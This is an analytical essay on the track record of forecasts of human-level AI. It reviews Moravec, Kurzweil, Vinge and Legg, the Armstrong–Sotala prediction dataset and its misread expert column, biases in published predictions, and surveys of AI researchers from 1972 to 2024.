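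Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured this efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible. Chess programs on ordinary phones now play better than Deep Blue while examining far fewer positions, so the computing a task needs also depends heavily on the software.

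### The dates each forecaster gave

**Moravec** (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that AI researchers' computers were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow. He thought the electronics industry could close the gap in ten years, and that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". That would have required an effort like the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, and nobody funded one. By the end of the 1970s he was allowing about twenty years for a supercomputer to match a human, if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did.

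In *Mind Children*, Moravec extrapolated ordinary computer prices instead of assuming that a special project would pay for the hardware. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. His new date was more than forty years later than his earlier one, mostly because of this change in assumed funding.

Moravec usually dated human-level AI later than 2030, the year readers sometimes attribute to him. In 1988 he seems to have expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty years, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected them to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He also predicted the order in which machines would match human abilities. They had already done so in arithmetic, were catching up in chess and theorem proving, and would master locomotion, hand-eye coordination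 and social interaction last. That order looks right for physical skills, but machines learned to hold a conversation much sooner than it suggests.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity. This is a higher bar than human-level AI, but Vinge also counted superhuman intelligence that came from computer networks, links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain.

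Vinge based his range largely on the hardware trend. He expected the software to be tricky and to involve "lots of false starts", so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. The event he predicted did not happen before his range began, and the range has not yet ended. His abstract gives a less careful deadline, "within thirty years", which passed in 2023.

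**Ray Kurzweil**, an inventor who had worked on reading machines and speech recognition, estimated in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. He still expected a $4,000 computer to match the brain's computing power by 2019, because he thought the growth of computing was speeding up. He predicted that machines would pass the Turing test by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept that date and put the Singularity, by which Kurzweil meant a much larger change than the arrival of human-level AI, in 2045.

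**Shane Legg**, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for about a decade when he tried to be more precise. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as his modal year, 2028 as his mean and 2018 to 2036 as his 90% range. Two years later he repeated the mode and mean and said the distribution was log-normal, with a long tail of late dates. If the years are counted from 2010, its median is about 2027.

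The researcher Carl Shulman objected in a comment that 90% was far too high a probability for an eighteen-year window when people with similar knowledge disagreed. He gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing had similar estimates to his, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman's objection was a good one, and Legg's own later estimate was much more spread out. In a 2011 questionnaire, he gave a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050.

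The agreement between Legg's and Kurzweil's dates should not be counted as two independent forecasts agreeing. Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his view around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Vinge also cited Moravec on the hardware. If Moravec and Kurzweil had been badly wrong about the hardware trend, all four forecasts would have been less accurate.

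### How the hardware dates turned out

| Hardware target | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^13 operations per second for $10 million | Before 2010 | 2004, for about $6 million |
| Moravec: 10^13 for $1,000 | By 2030 | About 2017 |
| Moravec: 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | Between 2020 and 2025 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 for $4,000 | 2019 | Missed by a factor of about 40 or more |
| Legg: a supercomputer with 10^18 | 2020 | 2022 |

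The supercomputer Moravec predicted turned out to be a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech. The cheap machines he predicted turned out to be personal computers with graphics cards, whose development was funded by people buying them for video games before AI researchers adopted them. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $699 card from 2020, exceeds 10^14 operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. The RTX 5090 reached that speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic in 2025, at a price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money.

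This comparison slightly favors Moravec, because he was counting general-purpose instructions, and graphics cards reach such speeds only when they do the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. But processing images and running neural networks both rely on that kind of calculation, so his dates still look very good.

Computers missed Kurzweil's 2019 target because his brain estimate was so much higher and computing growth did not speed up as he expected. His $4,000, worth about $6,100 by 2019, would have bought five of the best consumer graphics cards, which together managed about 5 × 10^14 low-precision operations per second. The price of computing was by then falling more slowly than in the late 1990s. Epoch AI's study *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) found that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a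 tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the predicted date by more than eight years.

Legg's date for 10^18 operations per second was about two years too early. The fastest supercomputer of 2020, Fugaku in Japan, reached 4.4 × 10^17 on the standard test, and Frontier in Tennessee passed 10^18 in 2022. Legg also expected 10^20 before 2030. xAI's Colossus cluster reached that in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips, if low-precision arithmetic is counted.

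Most of these were good predictions about computers. But IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, and it was no closer to holding a conversation than the chatbots of the time. Anyone who took Moravec's hardware date for the largest machines as a date for human-level AI would have been at least twenty years too early.

### Scoring Kurzweil's other predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, on subjects from wearable computers to life expectancy. People have graded them several times, with very different results.

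Kurzweil graded himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together make up the 86% that his admirers often quote.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *How We're Predicting AI*, wanted graders with no stake in the result. For *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), he divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through a website that gave points for good deeds, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

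In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers, most of whom rated every statement. The results were considerably worse, and the volunteers judged a prediction outright false in more than half of their roughly 3,000 ratings. Kurzweil had predicted, for example, that life expectancy would exceed a hundred by 2019.

The programmer Dan Luu was stricter still in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), a comparison of well-known futurists. He graded an archived copy of the Wikipedia list that a popular article had cited in support of the 86%, and got 7%.

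The gap between 86% and 7% is partly because the graders counted different predictions. Kurzweil scored only his predictions for 2009, which were ten years ahead, whereas Luu also included longer-range ones. Graders also apply different standards. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would be embedded in clothing and jewellery. A lenient grader can mark this right because such products were on sale, while a strict one can mark it wrong because hardly anybody wore them. Kurzweil also gave himself credit for predictions that came true a year or two late.

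The volunteers' results seem the most trustworthy, because several people judged each list and none of them was defending a reputation. They rated slightly under half of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions as correct, and a much smaller share of his twenty-year predictions. That is far below 86%, but still a respectable record for specific claims about technology.

Kurzweil's failed predictions are not enough reason to distrust his 2029 date for the Turing test. Many of them come from a few bad assumptions, such as that medicine and virtual reality would progress faster than they did, so they count for less than their number suggests. His predictions about AI were bolder than most people's in 1999, and they have held up better than his predictions about lifespan.

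### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Each staked $10,000, to go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions, and that a machine couldn't learn enough about this from reading. Kurzweil based his prediction on faster hardware and on scientists learning how the brain works.

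The rules, which the two published through the Long Bets foundation, are much tougher than those of any test described so far. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

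The bet is still open, and there seems to be no public record of anyone holding the full test. Jones and Bergen found that language models passed five-minute and fifteen-minute tests with ordinary interrogators. A two-hour test with a well-prepared judge is harder, because the judge can check for lapses of memory and try known tricks. But the models have improved since those tests, and developers have three more years.

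Kapor's argument has fared worse than his bet. The models that convince people they are human in the short tests learned almost entirely from text and other recorded data. Kurzweil's reasoning was also flawed, since engineers did not build these models by figuring out how the brain works.

### Whether Legg's target has moved

In November 2026 Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The date is almost the same as in his 2009 forecast, but that forecast did not include the word "minimal", so he might have kept the date by lowering his standard for AGI.

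The 2009 post refers only to "roughly human level AGI". In the 2023 interview with Patel, Legg defined AGI as a machine with the mental abilities people ordinarily have, and gave it a 50% chance by 2028. By December 2025 he was distinguishing minimal AGI, which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from full AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements like new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

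Legg's target has hardly changed since 2023, when he was already describing what he now calls minimal AGI. The original wording was too loose to tell whether the target changed between 2009 and 2023. Anyone who took "human level" in 2009 to include the best scientists and composers would need to compare the forecast with full AGI, which Legg's 2025 estimate puts between about 2031 and 2034. The ambiguity therefore makes a difference of three to six years. None of his definitions covers manual work, so his forecast could come true while HLMI, as the AI Impacts surveys define it, was still some way off.

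Legg has at least proposed a way to decide whether minimal AGI has arrived. An AI system would first have to pass a broad range of tests of ordinary cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system's workings would then spend months looking for something that most people can do and it can't. If they found nothing, he would accept that minimal AGI had arrived. He evidently thought in September 2026 that it had not, since the opening essay of the DeepMind Institute, which he wrote with James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, begins "As we near AGI".

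Legg's confidence has changed much more than his date. Under the curve he described in 2009 and 2011, human-level AI had just under a 50% chance of arriving by now. If it hasn't arrived, its chance of arriving by the end of 2027 is only about 14%. Legg now puts that chance at 65%, so what he has seen since 2011 must have persuaded him that it is close.

His other predictions had mixed results. At the end of 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It could caption pictures, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound and arrived more than two years late. In 2009 he had also guessed that artificial neural networks and related methods would fill the role of the brain's cortex within ten years. Later progress did come from neural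 networks, though not from the particular types he listed.

### Does hardware bring the software?

The standard objection to all these forecasts is that a fast computer is useless without a suitable program. McCarthy believed this in the 1970s, and Blue Gene/L's failure to produce human-level AI in 2005 seems to support his view. Moravec and Legg both answered the objection.

Moravec's argument was historical. From 1960 to 1990 the power of computers in general grew about a hundred thousandfold, but the machines available to individual AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second. Budgets fell and research groups multiplied, so researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. After 1990 their machines began to get faster, and within a few years programs could transcribe speech and vans could steer themselves over long distances. Chess programmers had kept their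 access to the fastest machines throughout, because companies liked the publicity, and their programs had improved steadily for forty years.

That is suggestive, but chess is a much better defined problem than vision or speech. Researchers in the 1990s also had better statistical methods, and Moravec didn't try to separate their effect from that of faster computers.

Legg said in the Patel interview that he expected the right software to appear because, as computing power and data grow, methods that can use more of both become more valuable, so more people look for them. Once they find one, extra computing power and data become more valuable too, which attracts more investment. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train models on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

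Events since 2012 have followed this account fairly closely. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Its design was similar to networks from the 1980s and 1990s, but its makers used two graphics cards to train it on over a million labelled photographs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) showed that language models' prediction errors fall smoothly and predictably as developers use more computing power, data and parameters. In *Dwarkesh Patel* (Bankless), Patel cites estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year for a decade.

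Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: training on text, reinforcement learning, longer computation when a model answers, and the software that turns models into agents. The first three are largely ways to use more computing power.

Better methods have also mattered. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Part of this gain came from ideas like the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But researchers usually find and test such ideas by running many experiments, which also takes computing power, so it is hard to say how much credit belongs to the ideas themselves.

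The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2005, but it exposes a flaw in the original method. Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second is for running a finished mind, and training one takes far more computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which would take more than 6,000 years at Moravec's rate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast tried to fix this flaw by directly estimating the computation needed for training.

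This also means that Legg was wrong in 2009 to say that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer. Even if he had had the program for training GPT-4, the fastest supercomputer of that year would have needed more than three centuries to run it.

Moravec partly foresaw the solution. In 1998 he suggested that supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's brain would learn from large collections of examples, and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot. But he misjudged the economics, because he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when "inexpensive original-model humans" were available. A company can rent out a trained model to millions of people at once, which makes it worth spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and now billions, on training.

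Moravec's hardware date contains two large errors in opposite directions. He left out most of the computing that a mind produced by learning requires, which made the date too early, and he assumed that AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines, which made it too late. AI did take off in the 2020s, but a forecaster who had corrected only one of these errors would have been less accurate.

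## The collection of 95 public predictions

Simon, Moravec and Kurzweil are famous partly because their predictions were striking, so their records are a poor guide to how well people in general have dated human-level AI. A broader sample comes from around 2012, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for statements about the future of AI published since 1950. They found 257. Many gave no date, because the collection also included philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think without bodies.

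Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI were able to interpret 95 of the statements as dates for human-level AI. Their 2012 analysis lent support to the popular but exaggerated belief that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. It also lent support to another popular belief, which came from a misread spreadsheet, that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

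### From a sentence to a year

Very few forecasters named a year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, as he explains in *AI timeline prediction data*. He used the 50% year if someone gave one, the midpoint if they gave a range, and the median respondent's answer for a survey. He did not adjust dates that were only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, because the collection had roughly as many of one kind as the other.

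Loose wording forced him to make judgement calls. "Within thirty years", written in 2000, could mean 2030 or a range with its midpoint in 2015. AI Impacts, which later reworked the collection, points out in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that using the midpoint for "within" can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

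Armstrong published the data with and without his own estimates, so that others could interpret the statements for themselves. He also included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He classified it as non-expert and no longer stands by it.

### The findings of 2012

The 95 predicted dates varied widely. Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Two years later, Armstrong and colleagues reported that the standard deviation was 26 years even without the seven dates after 2100.

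The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Of the 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and the waits they had forecast looked similar. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

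Nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year band, so "always twenty years away" describes only a minority of them. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) also offers a fairly innocent explanation for the cluster. Someone with no idea when a technology will come may feel that ten years is the soonest reasonable answer, since nobody can see a clear path to it, and that anything over fifty would be overconfident. Most guesses would then fall between ten and fifty years.

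### Why experts might be bad at this

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor results before they looked at the data. They relied on work by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that how well experts judge depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly, find out quickly whether they were right, and can break a problem into parts. Weather forecasters have all of these advantages, whereas people who predict human-level AI are dating a single event with no precedent and may well not live to find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala found that only one of the ten features on Shanteau's list clearly helps AI forecasters, which is that people expect them to make some errors.

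They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that hard work and money reliably produce, like a new video game or a faster chip, and people can predict it reasonably well. Insight needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, because they saw no way to estimate when someone would prove it. The distinction may be less sharp than it looks, because if more computing power leads people to the right ideas, as Shane Legg expected, insight is partly a product of grind.

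### Judging a prediction without a score

Most of the 95 predictions could not yet be scored, so the 2014 paper proposed judging a prediction by how its maker arrived at it. The first step is to classify the claim as a date, a conditional scenario, a plan or a general argument, and to identify whether it comes from a model, a trend, a comparison with past cases or judgement alone.

The second step is to turn the prediction into a testable claim about behaviour. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that AI is impossible. Armstrong and his co-authors extract the weaker claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

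The third step is to look for hidden assumptions. For a trend with no known cause, the suggested test is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test because it seems to need little more than a market economy and a lasting technological civilisation. The economist Robin Hanson's model does worse because it predicts the next great economic transformation from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry, and the industrial revolution could plausibly have begun much earlier or later.

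The reader asks how far to trust the forecaster only after that. Experts earn more trust if they have a track record and are willing to make clear predictions that could fail. For non-expert forecasters, the paper recommends imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury had made the same prediction and checking whether it becomes less convincing.

The paper's own examples cast doubt on how much this sensible advice helps. The Dartmouth proposal does well by these standards, because its authors had built computers or founded relevant branches of mathematics, and they broke the problem into parts. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who attacked the field in 1965, had no background in AI and was openly hostile to it. Yet he was largely right and the Dartmouth group was wrong. Armstrong and his co-authors admit that by all reasonable measures it should have been the reverse. Two famous cases can't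 disprove a method, but a careful reader applying this one in 1965 would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

### The misread column

Grace (2016) undermined the finding about experts four years later, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, by pointing out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. One of its eight columns for how people had reached their predictions was headed "expert authority". Exactly 62 entries carried that label and 33 did not, matching the numbers of supposed experts and non-experts.

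The label seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that someone else had relied on experts. AI researchers who offered an argument could therefore be classed as non-experts, as Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were, although both work on AGI. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who quoted Minsky, was classed as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, I. J. Good and two others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons only some of the time. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant. He added that Grace could find the mistake only because they had published their data.

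Armstrong then recounted the predictions using four groups that AI Impacts had defined by people's apparent field of work. The first two columns of figures below come from his recount, which Grace published. The last column gives AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
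| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The medians come from small groups, with six predictions each from futurists and from others, and 13 and 16 from the two groups of researchers. Still, the differences are large. Futurists gave much the same dates as AGI researchers, and other AI researchers' dates fell between theirs and everyone else's, so the differences don't simply separate experts from amateurs.

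Two groups that predict the same spread of dates for a single event must be equally accurate, whenever it happens. The 2012 conclusion would therefore have been quite strong if the labels had been right. But groups whose dates differ by decades can't all be equally accurate. Judged by their median dates, AGI researchers will have been closer than other AI researchers if human-level AI arrives before 2042, and further off if it arrives later. The "others" will have been closest only if it arrives after 2076. Progress up to December 2026 makes the earlier dates look better, but until human-level AI arrives, the collection can't show whether experts predict better than other people.

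The predictions made before 2000 are the closest thing to a test. Seven AI researchers from that period gave a median date of 1988, which has passed without human-level AI, and eight futurists gave 2031, which is still open. The researchers made most of their predictions much earlier than the futurists did, so their error may be due to when they were writing rather than worse judgment.

### Do new predictions repeat the old mistakes?

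Armstrong and Sotala's other worrying result was that the failed predictions looked like the rest. In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts rejects the inference that people still predict in the same way, because predictions with short waiting times fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted human-level AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By 2012, six of the nine predictions would have failed: three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. The failures would average about 17 years and the full set 20, even though nobody's habits had changed. If the failures instead match the full set, that suggests habits did change.

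A better test is to compare old predictions with new ones directly. AI Impacts did this after cleaning up the collection. It removed duplicates, survey results that had been entered as a single prediction, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. (In 1962, for example, Good predicted human-level AI for 1978, and in 1970 he predicted it for about 1994.) It also added some missing predictions, for a total of 65.

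AI Impacts then replaced Armstrong's single year with two bounds. The first is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist, and the second is the latest year by which it implies that such AI is more likely not to exist. "In about 2045" sets both bounds at 2045, while "not by 2080" sets only the second. The median was 2037 for the first bound and 2033 for the second, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules. The true median is probably somewhat earlier than 2037, because a person who expected AI by 2020 but was asked only about 2060 would count as predicting 2060. The choice of rules makes surprisingly little difference, given how vague the original statements were.

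Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and its waiting time was only 0.13. Forecasters therefore seem to have kept pushing the date later as time passed. Muehlhauser judged from a chart of the same predictions and surveys that the median predicted date had moved about one year later per calendar year.

The unchanging thirty-year gap is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong. If human-level AI had a constant 2.3% chance of arriving each year until it arrived, the median wait would always be thirty years. A forecaster who believed this should have predicted 2010 in 1980 and 2030 in 2000. But the chance is unlikely to have stayed constant while computers became vastly faster. Expert forecasts have also moved much closer to the present in the last five years, which breaks the pattern.

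The six predictions from before 1980 do stand out. All had waiting times below the overall median of thirty years, which had a 1 in 64 probability of happening by chance. But six is a very small sample, and Donald Michie's survey of the early 1970s, which reached about ten times as many people, found much less optimism. The early sample also lacked pessimists. Armstrong noted in his first post on the data, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), that nobody before the 1990s had given a date more than fifty years ahead. Early doubters tended to call AI impossible, so they gave no date to plot.

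### Just in time to be saved

Another theory is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, gave a talk about colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She had plotted the dates they predicted for this against the years they would turn seventy, and according to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched for everyone. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

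The writer Kevin Kelly named the idea the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. His version is weaker, holding only that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Even assuming that every forecaster in his sample would live to 100, Kelly found that only half expected the Singularity before they died.

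Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only twelve of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and about nine would have done so by chance if the differences had been spread evenly over sixty years. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI (−0.017). Under the stronger version, the correlation should be close to −1, since each extra year of age leaves nearly one year less to live.

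The strong version is therefore wrong for human-level AI. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, suggests that it might still hold for the predictions Maes studied, because copying a mind into a computer would save its owner from death, while human-level AI by itself would not. The weaker version is hardly worth testing, because most people in the collection, whatever their age, gave waiting times of less than fifty years, which is how long a forty-year-old who expects to live to ninety has left.

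### Who makes public predictions

People choose whether to publish a date, and those who expect AI soon have more reason to. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a collector will never learn of the later dates. Compilers can introduce the same bias. The original collection counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitch Kapor as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

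AI Impacts estimated how much publication skews the median date by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. The median date in AI researchers' public statements was 2051, compared with 2062 in the blogger Alexander Kruel's interviews with a similar group. For AGI researchers, the interviews gave a date two years earlier than the statements. Overall, AI Impacts thinks publication makes the median less than a decade too early.

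That comparison can't detect a second bias, which arises because people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to go into the field, and which affects surveys just as much. AI Impacts estimates in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that it shifts predictions by decades. This estimate is hard to check, and calling the effect a bias assumes that the optimists are wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the heads of AI companies as obviously selected for optimism, but also ranks them among the people who have been most right about recent progress.

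The collection is also less diverse than its size suggests, whether counted as 95 entries or 65. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser traces about 70% of the predictions to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and the people Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups read and influence each other, as Kurzweil influenced Legg, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

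Selection still affects newer lists. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, found that its collected predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, and warned that people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect a lot of progress. Todd's 2026 review, which relied largely on solicited forecasts, found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The two cover different periods and questions, but self-selection would produce a gap in that direction.

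### The count in December 2026

Fifteen of the 95 dates had passed by 2012. Since the median is 2030, at most 47 can have passed by December 2026. If human-level AI doesn't exist by the end of 2030, more than half of the predictions will have been too early, and there will be much stronger evidence of general optimism than there was in 2012. If Demis Hassabis is right that AGI is two to three years away, the median will have been almost exactly right.

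Even then, most of the individual forecasters would have been badly wrong, because their dates were so spread out. They also weren't all predicting the same thing. Grace (2015) observed in *Update on all the AI predictions* that some meant a nearly perfect replica of a human and others meant software that could do a person's job more cheaply. She found little reasoning behind the dates and guessed that most were close to gut reactions.

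Predictions of human-level AI made before 2000 may turn out to be more accurate than those made since. By AI Impacts' first bound, the earlier predictions have a median of 2024 and the later ones a median of 2042. If human-level AI arrives before 2033, the earlier median will have been closer, despite that group's reputation for wild optimism. But that median falls between the dates given by researchers, who mostly expected human-level AI by the 1980s or 1990s, and those given by futurists, who expected it around 2030, so the futurists would deserve most of the credit.

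## Surveys of AI researchers, 1972 to 2024

Surveys can include people who would never have published a prediction. Donald Michie, who ran an AI laboratory in Edinburgh, carried out the earliest one that people still cite. In 1972 he asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when a computer would show intelligence at the adult human level. They could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Hardly any chose 5 or 10 years, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

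Michie's respondents were much more cautious than the people the public heard from, such as Simon. The common belief that a whole generation of scientists expected thinking machines by 1980 therefore comes from a few prominent ones. Michie's median was also fairly accurate. It was only a few years early by the standard of Chen and his co-authors, who think that language models already have general intelligence. By the stricter HLMI standard, the date has passed without human-level AI, though respondents who picked "50" from a list of five options were giving only a rough date.

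Most polls in the 2000s took place at conferences, and their results depended heavily on who attended. At AI@50, a 2006 meeting for the anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of those polled said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. In 2009, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build AGI, gave a median estimate of about 2040 for human-level AI. At a 2011 conference on machine intelligence in Oxford, the median estimate from 35 participants was 2050.

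The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom then polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 people replied. Each group's median date for human-level AI was between 2040 and 2050. People who attended AGI conferences again gave earlier dates. The group with the best credentials was the hundred most cited authors in AI, but only 29 of them replied, with a median of 2050.

From 2016 onwards, AI Impacts instead wrote to everyone who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences. It has run four of these surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the latest, from December 2024. A separate team surveyed a similar population in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*.

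| Year | Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 | – | Adult human-level intelligence | About 2022 |
| 2006 | AI@50 | – | – | Every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| 2009 | AGI-09 | 21 | – | Human-level AI | About 2040 |
| 2011 | Oxford conference | 35 | – | Human-level AI | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 |
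| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 21% | HLMI; full automation | 2061; 2136 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 296 | – | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 17% | HLMI; full automation | 2060; 2164 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI; full automation | 2047; 2116 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | 1,580 | – | A famous unsolved problem in mathematics | About 2054 |

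Only the AI Impacts dates for 2016, 2022 and 2023 in the last column are directly comparable. They suggest that researchers became more confident in 2023. The column also suggests that researchers lost confidence between 2013 and 2016, but this is doubtful because the surveys in those two years went to different people and asked different questions. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions, while AI Impacts asked about every task, which is harder.

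### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date, which no survey respondent gave, by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves.

AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, for the first calculation. A gamma curve can pass through any two of a person's points but usually misses the third. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that some of the curves fit badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that went through all three points, however, the combined result hardly changed.

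In the second calculation, which matters far more, AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. For 2100, the same three give 20%, 95% and 99%, so the mean is 71% and the median is 95%. The mean is above the median for 2040 because one researcher gives a much higher probability than the others, and below it for 2100 because one gives a much lower one. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, full automation and all four individual occupations in the survey.

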